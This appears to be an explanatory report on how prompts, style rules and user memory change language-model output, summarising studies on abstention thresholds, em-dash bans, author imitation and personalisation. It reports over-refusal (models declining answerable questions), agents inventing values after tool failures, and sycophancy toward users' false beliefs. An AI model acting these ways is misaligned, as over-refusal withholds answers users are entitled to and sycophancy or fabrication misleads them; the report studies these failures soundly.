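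Users presumably want the model to leave out false claims and keep true ones, but a word limit doesn't specify which claims to leave out. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead trained a model with a reward for answers that retrieved documents did not contradict. Its average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

### Asking the model to admit ignorance

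Permission to say "I don't know" does change what models do. Whether it helps depends on which questions they decline. Imagine a model that would get 40 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all, and a system prompt that makes it decline 50:

| Which questions the model declines | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
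| 50 at random | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40% |
| 50, mostly ones it would get wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| 50, all ones it would get wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |

All three cautious versions make fewer errors than the original, but only the last does so without losing correct answers. A company could still advertise any of them as a reduction in hallucination.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between how likely a model is to decline a question and how likely it is to get that question wrong. A score of 1 means that the model declines more often the more likely it is to be wrong, and 0 means that its refusals are unrelated to its errors. The researchers gave five open models four system prompts, from bold to cautious. Between the prompts with the fewest and the most refusals, the refusal rate rose by 98%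 of its average and accuracy on answered questions rose by 49% of its average, but the number of correct answers fell by 80%. The Refusal Index rose by only 7%, so the cautious prompts made the models decline more questions but hardly improved their choice of which to decline.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still refuse many questions it should answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, had the lowest hallucination rate on one task, counting only the answers it attempted, but refused 56.77% of the questions it should have answered.

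A more refined instruction specifies how sure the model must be to answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed a rule under which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention *t* points, where *t* is a threshold stated in the prompt. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* points on average, so the model should answer only when *p* is greater than *t*. For example, a model that is 60% sure should answer if the threshold is 0.5 but abstain if it is 0.75.

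Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models with three to eight billion parameters. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With this line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain far more often, but it lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points. The models had apparently responded to the phrase "I abstain" and not to the threshold. They also lost many correct answers. When they had to answer every question, they got between 35% and 61% right. A model that could answer 50 of 100 questions correctly but abstains on 91 loses at least 41 correct answers.

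Moon then made the task easier by giving the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. The threshold still had almost no effect. The average response to it was 0.037, on a scale where strictly following the rule would score 1. Asking the models to state their own confidence didn't help much either. They were only 6 points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than below it.

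Larger models do better but still perform poorly. Moon reports that the four frontier models in the study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by never answering. In another experiment, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 0.1.

The wording of an instruction also matters. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested prompts that told models to pass on a question if their confidence was below a given percentage. The prompt used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which passed on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. But 13 of 20 paraphrases with the same meaning made Gemma pass on more than 80% of the questions at the highest threshold. If telling a model to "say so if you don't know" has no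 effect, a different phrasing may work.

A model may also have no usable signal that it is wrong. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a model's internal signals mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, and are a poor guide to whether the answer is true. Some invented answers have a recognisable pattern inside the model, and training it to refuse those should carry over to new cases. Others have no common pattern, so the model can learn little from being trained to refuse them.

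Companies can also have software decide whether to let a model's answer through. In one of Moon's tests, software asked the model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, then converted the result into an estimated probability using questions with known answers. It let the answer through only if the estimate exceeded the threshold, which guarantees that a higher threshold never lets more answers through. This worked better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. But when Moon calibrated the software on one set of questions and applied it to another, it did worse than that line at 0.75. Training a model to obey the threshold isn't easy either. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which the hallucination rate stayed about the same whatever target the prompt contained.

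### When the model needs to look something up

If the weights don't contain a fact, the model has to get it from the context. Search adds web pages to the context, and retrieval adds passages from a chosen collection, such as a company's manuals. These are the right tools for facts that are recent, private, obscure or likely to change. If the museum changed its hours last week, its website can supply the new ones, but telling the model in the system prompt that it is an expert can't. An instruction such as "check the museum's website first" can still help by triggering the search.

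Looking things up introduces its own errors, particularly when the search finds nothing useful. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the Refusal Index averaged 0.48 when models relied on what they had learned in training. It dropped to 0.32 when the supplied text didn't contain the answer, and to 0.24 when the text contradicted itself. So a model given two different closing times may be worse at recognising that it doesn't know the answer than a model given none. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes a related problem in agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks. When a tool returned nothing usable, agents sometimes stated values that the tool had never supplied.

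A model may also have to recall a fact before it can look anything up. In an example from Phare, a user wants Argentinian restaurants near Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, and the search tool accepts only coordinates. The sample answer gives coordinates about 260 kilometres from the town, so even a perfect restaurant database would return the wrong places. Telling the model to be careful with coordinates wouldn't give it the right ones, but a second tool that converts place names into coordinates would.

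## Can instructions change a model's writing style?

Suppose someone writes a gardening newsletter with ChatGPT, and their custom instructions ask it to stay under 300 words, use no em dashes, and "write the way I do". A short program could check the first two requests by counting words and searching for one character. It couldn't check the third, because "the way I do" covers which details the writer picks, how long their sentences are, when they make a joke, and many other things they have probably never put into words.

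### Why some style rules are easier to follow

A ban on em dashes specifies exactly what to avoid, and the model can follow it by making a few tokens less likely. The user can easily see whether it worked. Companies can also train models to follow such rules cheaply, because software can check large numbers of training replies without anyone reading them.

A writer's voice depends on many small choices. Say each issue of a newsletter involves 40 choices that a regular reader might notice, and the model makes each one as the writer would 95% of the time. An issue contains two wrong choices on average, and only 13% of issues contain none (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). The wrong choices also differ from issue to issue, so the writer can't get rid of them by banning the ones in the latest draft.

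Many style instructions take at least some judgment to check. Claude Fable 5.1's system prompt includes an instruction never to use bullet points when declining a task (Breunig, 2026, *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*). Software could check this once a reply had been classified as a refusal. The same prompt also calls for "the minimum formatting needed for clarity", which takes judgment to assess. Identifying clichés takes judgment too, because counting repeated phrases isn't enough. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern with only a weak connection to what the passage needs. For example, a line of reassurance may suit a reply to someone who has just described a personal problem, but it may be a tic almost everywhere else.

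### The em dash

The em dash became one of the best-known signs of AI writing, and for a long time users could not get ChatGPT to stop using it. In an OpenAI forum thread, *ChatGPT's failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, one user complained that when they selected a sentence and asked ChatGPT to remove the em dash, the new version contained another one. Another user wanted an on/off switch for em dashes.

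In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT now obeyed custom instructions not to use em dashes. Before then, according to Engadget, it would ignore them. OpenAI promised an improvement only for users who put the ban in their custom instructions, according to heise online's *Sam Altman*. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI had ChatGPT write an apology for ruining the em dash, and that the apology contained one. Some users replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT breaking the rule, though a few examples can't show how often it did.

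*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) measured how well such a ban works, including on two later models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Freeburg asked for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, first with no style rule, then with a ban on markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists), and finally with em dashes banned too.

| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
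|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style rule | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| Markdown banned | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| Markdown and em dashes banned | 0 | 0 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

GPT-4.1, which came out before Altman's announcement, used two-thirds fewer em dashes under the full ban. But it still used more than the average of 3.23 per 1,000 words that Freeburg found in eight published human essays. At that rate, a 500-word reply contains about two, and most users would conclude the model had ignored the ban. In longer essays, GPT-4.1 used even more, at 6.97 per 1,000 words.

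The two later models complied fully, but GPT-5.4's result is weak evidence because it hardly used em dashes to begin with. Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence because it started from a high rate. However, the markdown rule alone had already removed 98% of its em dashes, and Freeburg never tested the em dash ban by itself. Freeburg also put the ban in the request and used no system prompt, so this is not a direct test of ChatGPT's custom instructions.

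Under the markdown ban, GPT-4.1 dropped all its headings and lists but kept most of its em dashes. Freeburg suggests that models learn to use dashes as dividers from markdown-heavy web pages, and that a markdown ban misses the em dash because it is also normal punctuation. In this theory, fine-tuning then strengthens or weakens the habit. A small Llama model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words before fine-tuning and none afterwards. Claude's results fit the theory less well than GPT-4.1's, because the ban removed nearly all of Claude's em dashes too. Freeburg attributes such differences between models to fine-tuning. The experiments don't rule out other causes he mentions, such as the many 19th-century books in the training data.

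By autumn 2026 the newest models rarely used em dashes, even without being told to avoid them. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study for the marketing agency Graphite, found that GPT-6 Astra used them 88% less often than human articles written before ChatGPT. Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as people did, and its successor, Opus 5.5, used them 99% less often than that. Someone who treats an em dash as proof of AI writing is now more likely to wrongly accuse a person than to identify text by GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

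### Losing one habit and gaining another

Druck's study compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. It counted "tells", meaning words, phrases and sentence patterns that a model uses much more often than people do. The best-known tells have become less common, but GPT-6 Astra still had around 3,700 tells, slightly more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the tells found in the two models appeared in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Astra also used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as human writers.

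Claude changed in much the same way. Graphite's *AI Tells: Opus 5.5 Update* (2026) counted 2,548 tells in Opus 5.5, only 4% fewer than in Opus 5, even though the em dash had nearly disappeared. Counting tells is a crude measure because it treats a phrase used at twice the human rate the same as one used at a hundred times that rate. On a measure of overall word choice, Opus 5.5 was 19% closer to human writing than Opus 5.

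Claude Fable 5.2 shows even more clearly that removing a telltale habit does not necessarily make a model sound natural. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026) reported on tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, in *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”*. Fable 5.1 used 6.4 em dashes per reply, while Fable 5.2 used about one every 20 replies. But Fable 5.2 had an estimated win rate of 25% against Fable 5.1 for natural expression. Anthropic has not explained which change in training reduced the em dashes.

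These results describe default style. As Franzen (2026) points out in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, Graphite did not tell the models to avoid known tells. But a user who bans a phrase can run into the same problem, partly for a simple mathematical reason. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so whatever a banned token loses, other tokens gain. Suppose that after "The tomatoes need water" a model would continue with:

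| Next mark | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 50% | 0% |
| Comma | 20% | 40% |
| Full stop | 20% | 40% |
| Colon | 10% | 20% |

The number of colons has doubled. These numbers hold only if the ban leaves the proportions among the other punctuation marks unchanged. A real instruction may also shift those proportions, perhaps towards full stops, but the user hasn't said what to use instead. If the complaint was that every sentence ends in an afterthought, the ban may not fix it, because a comma can introduce the afterthought just as well.

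Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured this kind of substitution directly. Language models keep giving the characters in their stories the same few names, especially Elara and Elias. The researchers had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. They measured repetition as the chance that two randomly chosen characters from a model's stories share a name. They also checked how many of the names appeared in official registers of first names.

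| Method | Chance that two characters share a name | Real first names in English stories |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 7.3% | 52% |
| Ban on the model's 20 favourite names | 1.6% | 20% |
| A reviewer checks names against a database | 1.0% | 38% |
| Software tracks names and rejects common ones | 0.4% | 44% |

Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition. It rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models, though the average increase was small enough to be due to chance. Each story was a separate request, so a model had no access to the names it had used in other stories. When asked for an unusual name, it could produce the same one every time. Letting models reason before writing did not help either.

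The list of banned names worked much better, but the models developed new favourites. Gemma 3 switched to Hemlock and one Qwen model to Zog. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. Only about a sixth of the repetition that the ban removed came back under new names, so their conclusion that such lists do not remove the problem is harsher than their figures suggest. The more serious problem was that the models began to invent names. In the German stories, the share of real names fell from 43% to 9%.

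The ban backfired for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Without the ban, it used proper names in only 12% of its stories and usually used descriptions such as "the detective" instead. When given a list of names to avoid, it named characters more often, calling 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. The chance of a shared name rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

In the most successful method, the model was asked to write the story with placeholders, then propose five sets of names and estimate a probability for each. Software counted the names used across all the stories and rejected sets that contained common ones. This used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. Most of the benefit remained without the counting, since repetition still fell by 89% when the software picked one of the five sets at random using the model's probabilities. A user could do roughly the same by asking for several options and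 choosing one with dice. The tests mostly used small or inexpensive models, so larger ones may respond differently to a plain ban.

A model can still replace one overused pattern with another after its weights are changed. *Antislop* (2025) introduced a method for training a model to stop using listed overused phrases. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a model trained this way and found that new names became common as the listed ones became rarer. *MUSE* (2026), a fiction-writing system, has its reviser check whether a correction has replaced one unwanted pattern with another. In one example, a round of corrections left "it" frequent and increased the use of "they".

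### Describing the style you want

If banning one habit leads a model to substitute another, a prompt can instead describe the style the user wants. In its advice on prompts, Anthropic considers "NEVER use bullet points" less effective than explaining that you prefer paragraphs because you find them easier to read and more conversational. The explanation helps the model make better decisions about related formatting that the ban doesn't mention, such as numbered lists, which the same user would probably dislike.

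Anthropic has also written a longer instruction against its own model's "mannered prose", which uses metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* covers writing style among other topics, and DAIR.AI Academy's tutorial *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* reproduces the paragraph on mannered prose. That paragraph contrasts "a dial worth turning" with the plainer "a parameter worth varying", explains why the first annoys readers, and tells the model to use a literal phrase whenever one is available. The tutorial argues that this works better than "Be concise", which states a goal but doesn't identify the phrases to remove.

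This is sensible advice, and it fits the names experiment, where a specific list did far more than a vague request. But neither Anthropic's bullet-point example nor the tutorial's single worked edit shows how often a model complies. The approach also requires the user to know what is wrong, and many people can tell that a paragraph doesn't sound like them but can't explain why.

### Imitating an author

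Users who can't describe a style can show the model examples instead. The most thorough test of this is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in a given author's style. The styles came from 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson.

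The prompt was far more detailed than a normal user's custom instructions. It contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style prepared by literature PhD students, and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author, which gave 150 pairs of human and AI passages.

For a second comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe the content of each excerpt. They then trained each model to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts. They left out the passages that the writers were imitating, so the model couldn't reproduce them. This gave another 90 pairs.

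The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged the pairs without knowing which passage was which, and no writer judged their own work. Both groups chose which passage was better written and which was closer to the author's style. For the style question, the readers also saw the original.

The researchers reported the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and anything below 1 means a preference for the human writers. After fine-tuning, their statistical model gave a 74% chance that a trained reader would pick the AI passage for style. The odds of picking the AI passage were 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.85, and the odds of picking the human passage were 0.26 / 0.74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8.1, which matches the reported 8.16 apart from rounding.

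An odds ratio of 8 can easily sound like eight wins for every loss, but here it means slightly fewer than three. The same arithmetic in reverse turns the other odds ratios into percentages:

| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted | AI passage chosen | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | AI passage chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
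| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Trained readers clearly disliked the text when the models had only a prompt. Once the models were fine-tuned, these readers clearly preferred the AI's imitation of the author's style, and had a weaker preference for its quality. General readers saw no difference in style with prompting alone, and already liked the AI's writing better. So whether prompting failed depends on whose opinion matters. A novelist who wants help with a draft may find the result unusable, but the gardener's subscribers may be happy with it.

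Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs that the text was AI-written. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models, even though those models had been given 20 examples of how the author wrote. It flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages and none of the human ones. Trained readers were less likely to choose a prompted passage when Pangram rated it more likely to be AI-written. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect before fine-tuning and practically none afterwards.

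The study does not show that fine-tuning is always better than prompting. It fine-tuned only GPT-4o, and for only 30 of the 50 authors, while the prompted results combine three models and all 50 authors. The fine-tuned models also learned from 583 times as many tokens on average as the prompts contained, so part of their advantage may come from the amount of text rather than the change in the weights. Among the fine-tuned models, however, authors with more text did not get better imitations. The passages were short, so the study doesn't show whether either method could sustain an author's style for a whole chapter. The human competitors were also imitating someone else's style, which is not how most writers do their best work.

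*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up paper, reports that experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of the prompted pairs and the AI writing in 62% of the fine-tuned ones. These percentages count majority votes, which makes the preferences look stronger than in the first paper. If each of three experts independently picks the human passage 73.5% of the time, at least two will pick it 83% of the time. The follow-up appears to use the same writers and pairs of passages, so it is not an independent confirmation. It also reports more about the readers' reasons. The 131 general readers mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences.

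The researchers then told 21 of the writers which of their favourites had come from AI. One was "pretty horrified", having expected to spot AI writing more easily. Another worried that they had rewarded readable passages when they should have looked for something more distinctive.

All three prompted models date from 2024, and newer ones may well imitate an author better from the same prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a simple rule about em dashes better, but that kind of improvement doesn't guarantee better imitation, because nobody has written down the gardener's voice as a rule. General readers do seem to like AI prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz that The New York Times ran in March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's. But readers can like a passage without recognising whose style it is in, and a user who asks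 for their own voice wants it to be recognisable.

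## What happens when a model is told about its user?

Suppose the gardener with the newsletter also has a user profile with four entries: a vegetable plot on heavy clay, ten years of experience, a preference for metric units, and a firm belief that digging in a little sand loosens clay. When the gardener asks how to improve the soil, the first entry makes the answer relevant, the second lets the model skip the basics, and the third determines the units. The fourth may lead the model to recommend sand, even though a little sand tends to make clay set harder.

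In the earlier notation, adding the profile *u* changes the model's output from p(y | s, x) to p(y | s, u, x). *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as caused by personalisation when the most probable answer is right without *u* and wrong with it. All four entries reach the model as ordinary text, so it has to infer that the clay is a fact to use and the sand is a claim to check.

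### What personal information improves

Some questions have no good answer without information about the user. Sun and colleagues built a test of 1,000 questions, half of which depended on a user's past conversations. Three small open models answered between 24% and 50% of that half correctly, depending on the model and on how the researchers supplied the history. Selecting the relevant parts of the history can help. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on requests for recommendations and advice. It scored 46% with the user's whole dialogue in its context and 55% with one memory system that stored and retrieved selected pieces.

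Personal information can also make advice more probing. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, had nine models answer 250 personal questions, such as how to avoid regretting a big purchase. Each model answered once with only the question and once with a short description of a made-up user added, and a judge model compared the two replies. The personalised reply accepted the user's view of the problem more readily than the other reply in only 27% of the pairs. A model told that the user worries about everything, for example, can suggest that the purchase may not be the real problem.

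### The Meta study

Bad effects are easier to find when the profile fits the user's claim. In the largest controlled test of this, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026), researchers at Meta generated 3,298 test messages for 953 synthetic personas. They tailored each message to one persona to draw undeserved agreement from the model. The messages concerned facts, morals, the user's self-image, the user's own work and the nature of AI, with tactics ranging from flattery to hostility.

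A reply counted as inappropriate agreement only if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction, so models could agree with true claims without penalty. A judge model made these decisions, which matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 replies.

The researchers ran 14 models under 13 conditions. One condition had nothing before the test message. The others combined a one-paragraph profile in the system prompt, a conversation of 32,000 tokens, or both. These are the main results, averaged over the models:

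| What came before the test message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The matching persona's profile | +6.97 points |
| A different persona's profile | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding questions | −1.45 points |
| 32,000 tokens including a persona's conversation, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| The matching profile, then the maths, science and coding | +2.42 points |
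| The matching profile, then the same persona's conversation | +3.53 points |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). Without a profile, the average rate was about 22%, assuming the different kinds of message were equally common, as the design intended. An increase of 7 points is therefore roughly a third more inappropriate agreement.

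The wrong persona's profile had almost no effect, so models don't become more agreeable just because their context contains a profile. Presumably a profile changes the reply only if it makes the claim look more reasonable or more important to the user. A description of a retired pilot, for example, wouldn't lend much support to a message praising sand.

The intervening text weakened the profile's effect by nearly half. The science conversation alone lowered agreement by 1.45 points, and adding the profile brought agreement to 2.42 points above the baseline, so the profile itself added 3.87 points. After the same persona's conversation, the profile added only 1.82 points. Distance may explain part of this second drop, but the conversation had also already revealed much of the profile's contents.

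The way users phrased their messages mattered more than the profile did. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and with 14.0% of those in which the user seemed open to it. This 20-point gap was almost three times the effect of the profile. High stakes made no consistent difference.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the experiment a stress test. Every message was designed as a trap and the personas were synthetic, so the figures don't show how often memory misleads people in ordinary use. The models were also older than the strongest ones available when the study appeared.

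### Two weeks of real conversations

Real users' histories can have much larger effects. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, making an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then put each student's history in front of ten requests for personal advice, all ending in a question like "Was I wrong?". They adapted these requests from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a conflict, using only cases in which the forum had blamed the person asking. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

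The history was either the full conversation or a memory profile that a model had condensed from it.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the full conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
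| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the five models, a memory profile summarising the user did far more harm than the conversations it came from. This is probably partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, while the conversations did not. The 45 points for Gemini therefore measure the combined effect of the profile and the instruction. OpenAI's 2023 wrapper for custom instructions was instead meant to discourage personalisation, and described the profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests.

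Some of the change had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers substituted generic conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. This conflicts with the small decrease that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found after filler text on maths, science and coding. The two studies used different models and different filler text, and either could explain the conflict. Llama 4 Scout's results are less reliable than the others, because long contexts often made it produce nonsense, and the researchers excluded 38% of the real conversations for that model.

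Jain and colleagues also tested whether models mirror their users' politics. Two models explained a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the conversation made no significant difference on average. But the better a model could guess a student's politics from the conversation, the more closely its explanations matched the student's views. With a very accurate guess, the match was a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than with no guess. A user could easily miss a shift of that size because each explanation would seem sensible.

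### Why factual questions gave a different result

In March 2026 Kelley and Riedl reported that personalisation did not systematically increase agreement with wrong answers on factual questions. They used 999 multiple-choice questions in philosophy and law, and added a line stating the user's strong belief in a particular wrong answer. That line lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. When the prompt also described the user, the drops were 15 and 16 points. In philosophy, eight of the nine models agreed with the wrong answer about as often with the description as without it. In law, the description reduced Mistral Small 3.2's agreement from 68% to 57%.

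The profiles explain much of the difference from the Meta study. Kelley and Riedl assembled each persona from random traits, such as age, income and agreeableness, and paired it with a random question, so a law question might follow an irrelevant description of an anxious retiree. These personas resemble the mismatched profile in the Meta study, which also had little effect.

The results also depend on the task. Kelley and Riedl's user had already named a wrong answer, which put heavy pressure on the model before the persona added anything. The model also had to reply with a single letter, so it couldn't soften its answer or leave something out. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a reply could fail just because the model tactfully didn't mention the user's fault.

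Kelley and Riedl used the same Reddit forum, and their results on open questions fit this explanation. Personalised replies were more comforting than generic ones in 64% of pairs and more tentative in 68%, but they put more blame on the user in 50%, which is what chance would give. So a random persona changed the tone but not the verdict, while the memory profiles in the other study did change the verdict. Those profiles described real users in detail and came with the instruction to personalise. Neither study tested the instruction separately, so it's unclear how much of the difference it explains.

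The model's role can also affect the result. Kelley and Riedl had models defend a position in a debate, and when the user disagreed, the personalised reply was more open in 73% of pairs. However, their judge model counted hedging words as openness, so this may again be mostly tone. In a longer test, one model argued with another for ten rounds. Giving the model a description of its opponent did not make it change sides significantly more often, but it did change sides more often when the opponent argued from personal experience, with stories about family, work and why the issue mattered. Those arguments contained new content as well as personal details, so part of the effect may be ordinary persuasion.

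### When memory contains the wrong answer

Unlike a random persona, which contains no opinion on a question of law, a memory can contain an opinion on the same question the user is asking. *MemSyco-Bench* gives the example of a user who once mentioned learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. Months later, the user asks neutrally whether it is. The product retrieves the old remark because it's on the same subject, and the model may treat it as evidence.

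Researchers call this memory-induced sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) also uses the term when a model adapts a factual answer to something it has inferred about the user, such as a political stance. The user may not notice the cause, because they haven't stated an opinion in the current conversation.

Xiang and colleagues tested seven memory systems on objective questions with misleading memories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, answered 74% correctly without memory and between 56% and 63% with it. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 49% to between 26% and 36%. Better retrieval wouldn't necessarily have helped, because in three of the systems more than 60% of all errors on the benchmark came after the system had found the relevant information.

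Outdated memories cause a similar problem. Qwen3-8B answered 53% of questions correctly when one system retrieved only the user's updated preference, and 26% when it also retrieved the old one, although the two groups contained different questions. The teacher who moved from third to fifth grade could get worse answers from a product that stores both grades than from one that stores only the fifth.

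Sun and colleagues found that factual accuracy fell steadily as they added more of a user's history to the context. They also simulated the effect on learners, using small models as students and larger ones as teachers. The students asked about 100 facts they had got wrong, and ended up 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher had the user's history. Real students might notice a suspicious answer and check it, so the simulation is weak evidence about people.

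### Personal details where they don't belong

A profile can spoil an answer without making it false. If the gardener asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, a comparison with garden gates may be accurate and still be a nuisance. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, call this over-personalisation. Their benchmark, first published in January 2026, has 1,700 test items based on the long conversation histories of 20 users. It covers three faults:

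- Irrelevance: the model brings in personal details that the question doesn't call for.
- Repetition: the model keeps returning to the same details, so its answers to different questions come out much alike.
- Sycophancy: the model accepts a false fact, takes the user's side in a moral dispute, or confirms a memory that doesn't exist.

Every memory system worsened the scores by 26% to 61% compared with the same model without memory. The more elaborate systems, which summarised the user's character or linked events, tended to do worse than those that simply retrieved old passages.

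Those totals exaggerate the damage, because a model with no personal details can't misuse them. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 out of 100 in the irrelevance category, which makes up a third of the total. The test with false facts is fairer, since a model can fail it with or without memory. With memory, GPT-4o-mini's score on that test fell from 81 to between 38 and 44, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to between 56 and 62.

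Memory also made models worse at noticing when a user refers to something they never mentioned. Suppose the gardener asks how to prune "the blueberries I told you about", but has never mentioned any. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 on questions like this without memory and between 22 and 27 with it. A model with no record of the user can easily deny remembering the blueberries, but one with dozens of notes about the garden has to notice that they are missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly either way, scoring 26 without memory and at most 17 with it.

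Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to retrieval. The memory systems supplied old material even when it had little to do with the question, and the models then gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention, on average, as each token of the question. This makes the memory a plausible cause of the bad answers, though high attention doesn't prove that it caused them.

Telling a model to abstain when it lacks a fact about the user may help. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) compared two ways of personalising a model for 50 synthetic users. One retrieved passages from the user's history and included a fixed instruction to abstain when the answer wasn't there. The other trained a small add-on to the weights for each user. Retrieval was 90 points better at declining questions about facts missing from the history, while the trained version was 47 points better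 at matching behaviour and style. Only the retrieval method is described as having the instruction, so the comparison doesn't separate the instruction's effect from that of the retrieved text.

### Telling the model to disagree

Many users try to fix flattery themselves. About 8% of the discussions examined in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) concerned custom prompts or instructions against flattery. One user had told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and gently correct factual errors, and was pleased with the result. Another recommended asking questions that don't hint at the answer you hope for.

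Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, wrote two system prompts to reduce sycophancy, one "reflective" and one "assertive", and tested them on two small open models from 2024. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, a user either suggested a wrong answer or cast doubt on the right one.

| Model and test | No instruction | Reflective prompt | Assertive prompt |
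|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, gave in to the user | 57% | 22% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gave in when the user offered an argument | 90% | 79% | 90% |
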